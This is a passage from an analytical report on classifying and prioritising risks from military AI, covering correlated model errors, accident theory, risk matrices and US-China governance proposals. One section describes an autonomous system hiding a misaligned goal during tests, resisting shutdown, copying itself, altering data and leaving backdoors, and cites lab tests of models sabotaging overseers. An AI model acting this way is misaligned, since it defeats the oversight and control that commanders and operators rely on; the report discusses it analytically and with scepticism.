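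| Result on a given day | Independent | One-tenth shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 90.4% | 91.3% | 99% |
| Exactly one failure | 9.1% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Two or more failures | 0.43% | 0.45% | 1% |
| All ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An inspector who assessed the functions one at a time would find a 1 per cent failure rate in each, and an expected total of 0.1 failures a day, in all three arrangements. The fully shared arrangement would look better in a daily log because it has the most days without a failure. But its failures are far worse, because all ten functions fail at once and the army can't move staff from working functions to cover for the lost ones. Even in the middle case, the chance of losing all ten on a given day rises from practically zero to 1 in 1,000, while the chance of two or more failures barely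 changes.

Reliability engineers have studied common-cause failure since at least 1977, the date of a chapter on estimating its probability in nuclear systems that *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) cites. The false alerts of 1980 were a military case. The Department of Defense's memo to the president, *False Missile Alert* (1980), traced three incidents in two weeks to a single multiplexer, a device that prepared NORAD's messages for other command posts. One of its circuits randomly replaced zeros with twos in the field for the number of missiles.

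The command posts therefore received different numbers, which helped expose the error. A shared AI model might instead give every post the same wrong number. NORAD also could not see what it was sending to the other posts until engineers added a display after the incidents.

Today's shared components include software that buyers may not think of as AI. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* reports that US Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites all run operating systems derived from Linux. These systems may run different versions, so a flaw in one may be absent from the others. The Linux name alone is little evidence of a shared flaw, so an inspector has to trace each system's dependencies.

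The US Department of Defense's voluntary *Defense AI Guide on Risk* offers a partial method for this. Assessors score each AI capability separately and then estimate, as a percentage, how strongly one influences another. If the first has a score of 7 for social risks and the influence is 30 per cent, they add 2.1 to the second's score. This records that one system depends on another, but a commander could not tell from higher scores for ten functions that all ten may fail on the same morning. The probabilities in the ten-function example also all fall in the guide's lowest band, which runs from 0 to about 20 per cent.

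### Whether different models make the same mistakes

An army can reduce its dependence on one supplier by buying several models, but this helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Researchers who study *algorithmic monoculture*, the use of the same or similar models by many decision-makers, have warned that this may happen. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can be the best choice for each user and still leave everyone worse off, because they all make the same errors.

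Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on the answers of more than 350 models. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On a harder set, with up to ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

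Buying from another company helped only a little. On the first set, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more than two from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake. A force that uses one language model to check another's target list could have this problem.

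Buying worse models to avoid shared errors can make joint failures more common. Two models that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, always on the same questions, fail together in 10 per cent of cases. If each were instead wrong 40 per cent of the time, independently of the other, they would fail together in 16 per cent.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now outdated, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell exactly together. Taken at face value, averaging the three forecasts would reduce random error only as much as averaging

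3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent ones. But Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two people who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a similar objection to the whole field, including the study by Kim and colleagues, which Nikhil Garg also worked on. Two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two vehicle classifiers each mislabel 2.5 per cent of clear pictures and 40 per cent of foggy ones, and a fifth of the pictures are foggy. Each is wrong 10 per cent of the time overall, so an analyst who ignored the fog would expect them to fail together in 1 per cent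 of cases. They actually do so in

0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² ≈ 3.3 per cent,

although neither has any influence on the other.

When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. The data cannot show whether this is because the models are more independent than earlier studies suggested or because the adjustment hides errors they share. The analysis infers difficulty from how many models get a question wrong, so if all of them share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard and the adjustment removes the agreement it causes. Jo and colleagues found signs of this when they analysed OpenAI's models alone. The models seemed unrelated until they added other companies' models to the comparison.

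Both classifiers give the commander wrong answers in the fog whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the models share a gap in their training data, adding one trained on different data may help. If the pictures are too poor, a third classifier will probably fail too, and the army needs a different sensor.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) supports this point with a simulation of three AI reviewers, two of which had to approve an action. When all three received the same faulty evidence, they approved unsafe actions 97.3 per cent of the time. Using different models reduced this only to 96.8 per cent, but giving the reviewers separate routes to the evidence reduced it to 6.7 per cent. Reviewers with separate routes also disagreed far more often, which could alert a supervisor to the fault. The simulation's programmers chose how much difference a change of model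 made, so these figures illustrate the argument but do not measure any real system. Still, three excellent models using the same outdated target database would probably all mistake a school for a naval building.

### How far the evidence covers military systems

None of these studies tested a system that armed forces use. The closest military evidence comes from simulated crises, and it is mixed. Jensen and colleagues compared every pair among eight models in their nuclear benchmark. They found that 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in their choices on questions about escalation, but none differed significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons. The second result may partly reflect a weaker test, which used 25 scenarios and two options, compared with 76 scenarios and five options for escalation.

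Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that students received in four crisis exercises. Agreement among the models was moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and it weakened in later rounds. Payne likewise describes models with distinct strategic characters. Replacing one model with another can therefore change the advice a headquarters receives.

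Models that usually behave differently may still react the same way to a change in conditions. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 320 games that could end in war. In the basic version, 65 per cent of games did. When the models knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, all four went to war in every game. A force that had compared the models only under the basic rules might have expected their differences to stop them from all failing in the same way.

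These experiments cannot show how often models are wrong together, because they measure whether models choose alike, and most of the choices have no agreed right answer. A direct test could borrow a design that *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* proposes for insurers. An army would run its targeting and logistics tools on a shared model, then on separately trained ones, using the same data and procedures, and count how often both tools failed together in each setup.

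It could also learn from its own failures if it recorded the date, the function and the component involved. NORAD kept no record of such failures before June 1980. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that its computers and communications equipment produced false data perhaps two or three times a year.

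## Where cause and consequence cannot be kept apart

In the worked example, each square held one cause and one damaged capability. Real accidents are often harder to place. Some happen without any part breaking, some involve one failure causing another, and some harm comes from systems that work exactly as intended. A flawed system might even start working against its own side. Some critics also doubt that "AI" is a single subject.

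### Accidents without a broken part

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and they are *tightly coupled*, meaning one event follows another too fast for operators to step in.

Suppose the software on an army's helicopters switches off their radio beacons whenever a radar tracks them, so that the enemy cannot locate them. The same army's air-defence software treats any aircraft that switches off its beacon near the front as hostile. Both programs pass their tests. When a battery's radar tracks a friendly helicopter, the helicopter switches off its beacon and the battery shoots it down. An investigator would find no broken part. Testing every combination in advance is rarely practical, since ten programs with four modes each have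 about a million (4¹⁰) combined states.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the study of past disasters to AI. They argue that accidents arise from combinations of factors and may have no single root cause. They cite the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, where they say investigators found no specific component that had failed. That example is debatable, because the reactor's control rods could briefly raise its power as they entered the core, and many engineers would call that a design fault. In the helicopter case, two contradictory rules were a similar fault. But "bad design" fits so many accidents that an official would learn very little from the label alone.

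Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts who use her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), work in four steps:

1. They list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback the controller gets.
3. They ask when an order would be dangerous: if nobody gives it, if someone gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
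4. They look for reasons why that might happen.

For the battery, the order to fire is dangerous when a silent aircraft is friendly, and the diagram would show that the battery cannot tell whether it is. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to AI and notes that a loss can occur even when every part of a control loop works properly. There is some evidence that the method is practical. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. However, those incidents concerned the reliability of online services, and the engineers already knew they had happened.

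Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, applies Perrow's and Leveson's theories of accidents to military AI. In one example, an intelligence program labels an ambiguous signal as hostile movement. The label appears on shared screens, and several levels of command treat it as established before anyone has explored another explanation. Vuletić argues that AI tightens the coupling between parts of a force, so such errors spread further. His analysis is purely conceptual, so it explains how these accidents could happen but cannot show that AI has made them more common. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular system also has to identify the interactions that matter in that system.

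An accident with no single cause still has several contributing causes. The usual example of Perrow's theory is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. It began when a valve stuck open in a reactor too complicated for its operators to understand in real time. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) points out that in the years before, staff had improvised responses to small anomalies until the improvisations became standard practice. Kroll and colleagues likewise argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind such disasters and did not act on them. For instance, engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

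The best reply is therefore to allow several labels and record the order of events. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, does something similar for six large risks, giving each one seven labels and a step-by-step path from hazard to harm. The helicopter's entry might look like this:

| Step | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two offices write beacon rules without comparing them | Institutional cause: design |
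| 2 | Trials cover each program alone | Institutional cause: testing |
| 3 | The helicopter's beacon goes off | None, since the software worked as specified |
| 4 | The battery's software labels the helicopter hostile | None, since the software worked as specified |
| 5 | An officer approves the shot without a radio call | Possible automation bias |
| 6 | The crew die | Weapons: wrong and unnoticed |

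Accidents are harder to count by cause when each can have several labels. Suppose that 60 of 100 accidents involved distribution shift, 50 involved automation bias and 30 involved both, and that each accident needed all of its causes to happen. Eliminating shift would prevent 60 accidents and eliminating bias would prevent 50, but eliminating both would prevent only 80. Because 30 accidents appear in both counts, a pie chart of the causes would be wrong.

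Records of past accidents also give little help with interactions nobody has thought of. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control found that some organisations run dangerous systems with few accidents. Staff at these organisations watch for small anomalies, and whoever is closest to a problem can stop work, even before anyone knows the cause. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that these habits will transfer easily to AI, because many separate organisations build and run AI systems and people have less time to step in.

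In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both Perrow's theory and the research on high reliability organizations for using ambiguous concepts and confusing reliability with safety. The helicopter's software was completely reliable but unsafe, since it switched off the beacon every time.

### Failures that cause more failures

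The result of one failure often becomes the cause of the next, and a force's own choices may bring this about. When jamming cuts the link to a drone's pilot, for instance, the force can lose the drone or let software finish the attack. Wood and colleagues describe weapons built for this situation. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module that it says keeps a drone on target after the link fails. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can find fixed targets on its own in an emergency, using software trained on more than 800,000 images.

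Wood and colleagues calculate that 800,000 images would make just over nine hours of film at cinema speed, and ask whether that is enough for software that may kill people. The comparison probably understates the training, because carefully chosen stills can be far more varied than continuous film. But the software takes over in the conditions where a person would find it hardest to correct a mistake.

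Suppose a drone hits the wrong target on 1 per cent of flights with a pilot and 5 per cent without one. If the enemy jams 20 per cent of flights, the overall error rate is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 per cent.

If the enemy jams 80 per cent of the links, the rate of wrong hits rises to 4.2 per cent, although neither the pilots nor the software has got worse. An analyst would blame the software after studying only the wrong hits, but the jamming after studying only the lost links.

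The process can also feed itself. Pilots who fly less lose practice, so commanders hand more flights to the software, and the pilots lose more practice. Suppose 100 original failures each lead to 0.9 further failures on average, and each of those does the same. The total is

100 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,000.

Preventing half of the original failures would halve the total, and so would cutting the average number of further failures caused by each failure from 0.9 to 0.8. An official who saw only a list of 1,000 separate failures would miss the second option.

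Marais and Leveson argue in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* that analysing accidents event by event misses such patterns, and they propose models of how organisations change over time. Kilian makes harmful feedback loops a separate category in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), but admits that it is hard to tell which part of a loop came first.

The two axes still work if each label applies to one event at one time. A lost link can be the result of Monday's jamming and a cause of Tuesday's wrong hit, so an analyst only has to date the entries and connect them. That is not enough to estimate the figure of 0.9, however. Someone would have to follow a force for months and record how each failure changed what people did next.

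### Harm without a failure

In 1914, Europe's armies planned to mobilise by rail, on timetables so interlocked that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into the First World War, though historians still debate how much it mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use the example to show that a technology can do harm when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. They recommend a *structural perspective*, which means examining how a technology changes the choices people face.

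AI could speed up war in a similar way. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, told an interviewer that the United States would probably adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If every government reasons like this, each has to guess what the others will do. Suppose two rival states must decide whether to test new command software for a year or field it now. The table gives one state's score for each outcome, and the other state's scores mirror these.

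| | Rival tests | Rival fields now |
|---|---|---|
| **Test for a year** | 3 | 0 |
| **Field now** | 4 | 1 |

A state scores higher by fielding the software now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore field it, and each scores 1 when joint testing would have given each 3. If a more careful minister held one state back, that state would score 0. The result depends on the invented scores. If fielding first were worth 2 instead of 4, neither state would gain by abandoning joint testing. But with the scores in the table, two sensible governments make the world more dangerous without any software failing.

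A taxonomy of failures has no category for risks whose cause and consequence cannbe separated, which is the argument for adding a third category alongside those two. It is hard to decide what belongs in it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Kilian notes that some researchers consider most AI risks structural, in which case the third category would absorb most of the risks in the other two.

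A fatal crash in 2018 could count as a technical, human or structural failure. An Uber test car struck and killed a woman with a bicycle, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Kroll and colleagues say the automated system failed to recognise the woman. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the project. Both accounts may be right, since a car can detect an object without recognising what it is.

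People also disagree about what "structural" implies. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that "accident" suits the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner because people blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggested that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Yet Kroll and colleagues trace those crashes to business pressure, which others would call a structural cause.

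When something has failed, the cause axis can already record such pressure as an institutional cause. For the remaining cases, Chin usefully asks whether a system failed at something people wanted or succeeded at something they did not want. A government could list the unwanted successes separately, sorted by the incentives behind them and by who would have to act together to change those incentives. A separate list would be clearer than a third axis, which would need an entry for every failure too. It also fits the original proposal, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant to complement the study of accidents and misuse.

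### A weakness that becomes an adversary

*Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how a sufficiently autonomous system might become the enemy itself, whereas a software flaw is usually something that an enemy might exploit. Training may teach the system to pursue a stand-in for what its developers wanted. If the system can recognise a test, it may learn to hide this problem by behaving well during tests. Once an army gives it passwords, a memory and access to its networks, the system is in the position of a trusted insider and could alter the data that people see, copy itself elsewhere or leave backdoors for later use.

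Many researchers expect systems with very different goals to take similar intermediate steps, because almost any task is easier for a system that keeps running and controls more resources. A system whose only goal was to maximise confirmed targets would therefore have a reason to resist an officer who tried to switch it off, even if it had no hatred of anyone. One defect in its training would then count as both the vulnerability and the threat, which the Federation's formula treats as separate factors.

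Sceptics reply that the evidence comes mostly from laboratories. Models in controlled tests have manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation and resisted shutdown, but often in artificial settings and with explicit instructions to pursue a goal. These tests don't show that models are likely to behave this way unprompted in ordinary use. Anthropic's models have since caused harm outside the laboratory by breaking into real organisations' systems, but they were carrying out an exercise that people had set them, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing a goal of their own.

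The sceptics' point limits what a test result can tell an army. Suppose a model sabotages its overseers in 30 per cent of runs designed to provoke it, and an army gives it a million tasks a day. If one task in 100,000 resembles those runs, the army can expect

1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.3 = 3

acts of sabotage a day. If one task in a billion does, it can expect one in about nine years. Nobody has measured that share for a military system. A clean test record is not very reassuring either if the model can tell when it is in a test.

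The taxonomy can cover this possibility by adding a label for who or what acted, such as a person, software or both, while the original weakness stays on the cause axis. The label matters because it changes the response. After an ordinary error, engineers can correct the model and restart it. If the model may have worked against its users, they also have to cancel its passwords and inspect everything it could have changed. Investigators should record the actor's intent as unknown unless they have strong evidence, such as results from experiments like Anthropic's.

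### One list for very different software

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of system often do not apply to another. Facial recognition software may make more mistakes with some ethnic groups. A program that analyses intercepted radio calls does not process faces, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. A maintenance model may learn mainly from faults that aircraft survived, because the data from an aircraft that crashes may be lost. On this view, a single list of "causes of AI failure" is of little use, as a single list of causes of machine failure would be.

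Comparing three systems shows how far the objection holds. The classifier and the language model learn from data, while the route planner here uses only rules that engineers wrote to search a stored map for the fastest road.

| Cause | Image classifier | Language model | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions missing from the training data | Yes | Yes | No, but an outdated map has a similar effect |
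| Poisoned training data | Yes | Yes | No, but an enemy could add false roads to the map |
| Invented facts | No, it can only choose a wrong label | Yes | No |
| Instructions hidden in documents | No | Yes | No |
| An objective that rewards the wrong thing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automation bias | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of power or of a supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Human and institutional causes transfer almost completely because they concern the people around the software, while technical causes transfer only in part. If the planner had learned its travel times from past journeys, the first two rows would also apply to it.

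Even a cause that transfers may need a different remedy. Suppose one road takes 40 minutes with a 2 per cent chance of ambush, and another takes 55 minutes with a 0.1 per cent chance. A planner that minimises time will choose the first. If the commander would accept a delay of 1,200 minutes to avoid an ambush, the first road really costs

40 + 0.02 × 1,200 = 64 minutes,

and the second costs 56.2. An engineer can find this mistake by reading the planner's rules and correct it by adding a term. A language model with the wrong objective has no such line to read, and may need retraining.

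Design also matters among tools of the same type. Wood and colleagues think that GAMECHANGER, an application for searching US defence policies, avoids many of the problems of language models because it mainly finds documents and writes little. A tool that paraphrased the policies might replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning.

A cause axis with two levels would answer most of the objection. The upper level would hold broad causes, such as flawed data or a wrong objective, and the lower level would hold the failure mechanisms for each type of software. Wood and colleagues also observe that an intelligence tool and a targeting tool may make the same mistakes with different stakes, which gives some support to keeping the axes separate.

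### Changes and limits

Three of these objections require changes to the taxonomy. To account for interactions, each entry needs room for several causes in chronological order. Each entry also needs a label for who or what acted, because a system could be hostile, and a label for the type of software, because "AI" covers many types.

Feedback and structural risk limit what the taxonomy can do. An analyst can link one failure to the next, but the links alone will not predict what happens if the enemy doubles its jamming. An arms race in which every system works would not appear in a list of failures, so an official who took an empty cell in the table as a sign of safety could overlook it.

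## How governments can use the classification to set priorities

After classifying its risks, a government still has to decide which to deal with first. Officials have to judge how much harm each risk could do and how likely it is, or find a substitute for likelihood.

### The matrix that US forces already use

US military engineers rank hazards with a table of severity against probability. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 standard for system safety. An analyst gives each hazard a severity category and a probability level, then reads off the risk:

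| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The catastrophic category starts at one death or a loss of $10 million. An occasional event is likely to happen sometime in an item's life, while an improbable one generally has less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Before a programme exposes people to a known hazard, an official with the right authority must accept the risk. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the users must also formally agree.

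The current version of the standard is the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), which added material on civilian harm. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had since found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to write a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, or adopt a civilian standard. The U.S. Air Force's local safety rules from May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still refer to 882E.

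The matrix suits mechanical faults, such as a leaking fuel pump, better than it suits military AI, because its top severity category, "catastrophic", covers both a mistaken strike that kills one farmer and a false warning that starts a nuclear war. If the strike is occasional and the war improbable, the strike rates High and the war only Medium. Yet a strike that is certain to happen once causes one expected death, while a one-in-two-million chance of a war that kills 100 million people amounts to 50 (100,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000). The standard lets a service approve its own categories, and a service that wanted to compare these two risks would need several new ones above "catastrophic".

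For software, the standard already departs from the matrix. Engineers cannot estimate software's failure rate from past data as they can for a pump, so they combine severity with the amount of control the software has, which determines how thoroughly they must test it. Software that produces safety-critical information for a decision falls into the middle category of control if the system around it has several independent safeguards. If its failure could be catastrophic, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture and design, and test its safety in depth. For autonomous software of the same severity, they must also analyse the code. A programme that skips this work must record a higher risk, Serious for the software that informs decisions and High for the autonomous software.

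This approach is more useful for military AI because it doesn't require a probability, but it depends on counting the safeguards honestly. An officer who has a minute to check each target counts as a safeguard but may provide little protection. Analysing the code also reveals little about a trained model. A speaker at a 2023 conference of NDIA, a defence industry association, noted that the standard contained no guidance on machine learning.

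### Cox's proof that a matrix can mislead

Better categories would not solve the whole problem. Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If severe events are rarer than mild ones, using a matrix can be worse than setting priorities at random.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe his simplest case, a matrix with four cells. Here, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides both scales at 0.5. A risk rates Low if both values are below 0.5, High if both are above it, and Medium otherwise. Suppose that for every risk an army faces, probability = 0.75 − severity. Three invented risks then come out as follows:

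| Risk | Severity | Probability | Severity × probability | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies go to the wrong base | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| Aircraft stand idle for lack of parts | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| An aircraft strikes the wrong target | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

The risk with the lowest rating is the largest of the three. Any other figures that fit the formula also make Low risks larger than Medium ones. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the greatest product when they are equal, and two halves of 0.75 fall in the Low cell. Every Low risk therefore has a product of at least 0.125, and every Medium risk has a smaller one. An official who used the ratings to choose the larger of a Medium risk and a Low one would always be wrong, while one who chose at random would be right half the time.

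Cox also worked out which matrices avoid the worst mistakes, and the Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument. At a minimum, every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one, so a top cell cannot share an edge with a bottom cell. Suppose two adjacent cells both cover probabilities from 0.5 to 1, and the border between them is at a severity of 0.5. Multiplying probability by severity gives about 0.45 for a risk just below that border with a probability of 0.9, and about 0.30 for a risk just above it with a probability of 0.6. The smaller of these two risks is therefore in the cell for more severe events.

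The military matrix passes this test, since none of its High cells touches a Low one. But the test does not prevent misrankings that involve the categories in between, such as that of the mistaken strike, rated High, and the nuclear war, rated Medium. Cox added two more conditions. A small change should not move a risk from the bottom category to the top, and equal risks should get equal ratings, at least in those two categories. Only one three-by-three matrix meets all these conditions, and it gives the bottom rating to its entire lowest row and column. An improbable catastrophe would then get the same rating as an improbable nuisance, which few defence ministers would accept.

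It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were rarer, but the matrix put none of them in the wrong order across categories. The researchers had to generate extra data points to produce the error. They did find that risks within the Low category differed a thousandfold. They advise decision-makers to use a matrix as one source of information and not to let it determine the decision. Armed forces lack comparable statistics for most AI failures, so they could not check their own matrices this way.

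Even with perfect data, governments would have to make value judgments to rank risks. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, a critique from the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that likelihood and outcome do not determine a ranking until a decision-maker says how much each outcome matters. He reproduces a US Army matrix whose scores fit the formula 0.4 × likelihood + 0.6 × severity, with likelihood running from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4. He found no explanation of the weights, yet they affect the ranking. A catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8, and a nuisance that is almost certain scores 2.6. With equal weights, the catastrophe would score 2.5 and the nuisance 3.0, reversing their order.

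### Sisson's ways of ranking without probabilities

The matrix is hardest to use for crises between states, because nobody knows how to fill in the probability. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, addresses this problem in an article from an unofficial US–China dialogue. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run the dialogue since 2019. Sisson's main concern is harm to civilians. She divides an "AI-powered military crisis" into four phases:

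| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initiation | An AI system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not |
| Action | Other states see what the military platform does |
| Effect | People die or suffer injury, or the action damages infrastructure, military forces or the environment |
| Response | The harmed state limits the damage at home, fights the force it holds responsible, or retaliates |

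A response may involve more AI, which can fail or provoke in its turn, so the phases can repeat.

Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure that can start a crisis: an error engineers can identify, an error they cannot, and a natural distortion of a signal. She also lists four kinds of government use. A state may disrupt another system's function or destroy it, and may do either on purpose or through an accident or unauthorised act. Her initiation phase is wider than the cause axis because it includes deliberate acts in which nothing fails. Her effect phase resembles the harm recorded on the consequence axis, but she has no separate entry for the lost military capability.

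She does not rank the risks herself. She offers three methods and wants the two governments to agree on one before they decide what to govern:

- **Risk** is probability multiplied by seriousness. She says there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of such a crisis, even for a broad category.
- **Volume** is the number of foreseeable scenarios in which each category of system, such as surveillance or cyber, could cause a crisis. Some scenarios are unforeseeable, so the count is incomplete.
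- **Maturity** is how soon a system will be ready for military use. Governments would have to keep updating these forecasts.

With any of these methods, governments can put the most severe effects first, ignore severity, or combine several criteria. Sisson sees no basis for expecting one method to prevent crises better than another. An invented agenda for talks shows how much the choice matters:

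| Possible crisis | Foreseeable scenarios | Time until the system is ready | Worst effect on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surveillance drone strays over a border | 12 | 1 year | Tens of deaths |
| A cyber weapon spreads beyond its target | 7 | In use now | Thousands of deaths |
| Software that combines missile warnings raises a false alarm | 4 | 5 years | Millions of deaths |

Ranking by number of scenarios puts the drone first, ranking by maturity puts the cyber weapon first, and ranking by severity puts the warning software first. The number of scenarios depends on how finely analysts divide them. If they described each of the warning software's four false alarms separately for satellites, radars and a combined display, it would have 12 scenarios, as many as the drone. Governments that used the same list of causes and capabilities could at least count the same things, but the total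 would still not show how often any of them happens.

Sisson's objection to probabilities applies more to whole crises than to the failures that may start them. An army can measure how often its classifier mislabels lorries or its stock count is wrong, but not how often a rival would treat a stray drone as an attack. A government could therefore use measured rates to rank the frequent failures of its own systems, and use Sisson's other methods to set the agenda for international talks.

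### The replies from Beijing and Washington

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, one of three other members of the dialogue who replied to Sisson, agrees that the probabilities cannot be calculated and considers a technology's maturity the most practical measure. But an immature technology may suddenly come into use, so he suggests giving priority to systems close to deployment while monitoring the rest. He also wants rules on human control to depend on what a system does, which amounts to setting priorities by the capability at stake. Nuclear command and target identification would need strict control, while some logistics software could eventually run without it. He adds that humans often give only formal approval, so a state should be able to show that its control is real.

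Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, is more concerned with politics than with method. Xiao (2025) calls Sisson's work admirable but sees the United States and China in a *security dilemma*, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. The US government presents its export controls and investment screening as protection for national security, but from China's perspective they look like an attempt to contain its AI industry. Xiao describes rebuilding basic trust as "the only viable path forward".

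Xiao does see a use for Sisson's proposal. An academic discussion about how to rank risks could be a first step, because it would help each side understand the other. Xiao also recommends that the two governments:

- stop treating competition in AI as an existential struggle;
- agree on which sensitive areas are closed to cooperation, and avoid constantly widening them;
- cooperate on less sensitive matters, such as safety principles and best practices;
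- keep official channels open in a crisis;
- support global rules through the United Nations.

Sisson wrote that there are many methods for ranking the risks and that the two states need to agree on one. Xiao misreads her as saying that there is no method. The difference matters because diplomats can negotiate over existing methods without waiting for researchers to invent another. Xiao's stronger point is that a good method will not get governments to negotiate if they distrust each other's reasons for wanting it. Sisson largely accepts this. In her closing comment, she says the model is meant to be useful "when the time is right", not to prove or predict anything.

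Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, doubts that the two countries could verify an agreement even if they settled on priorities. The same AI software may run on civilian and military networks, and an observer can rarely tell whether a drone or satellite contains AI. He therefore prefers modest steps that neither side would regret.

### Measures that act on each axis

Sisson distinguishes *governance*, which makes a crisis less likely, from *preparedness*, which limits the damage if one happens. The two axes allow a similar division of the measures a government can take:

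| Measure | Acts mainly on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards | Causes | A winter trial before an army accepts a classifier |
| Secure data | Causes | Checks on who can alter the training pictures |
| Rules for suppliers | Causes | A second approved model in case a company or the government ends a contract |
| Limits on use | Consequences | No strike on the classifier's label alone |
| Fallbacks | Consequences | Radars that can contradict a satellite warning |
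| Hotlines | Consequences | A call to explain that a drone strayed by accident |

The division is approximate. An army that bans its classifier in snow limits the harm and also keeps the fault from being triggered.

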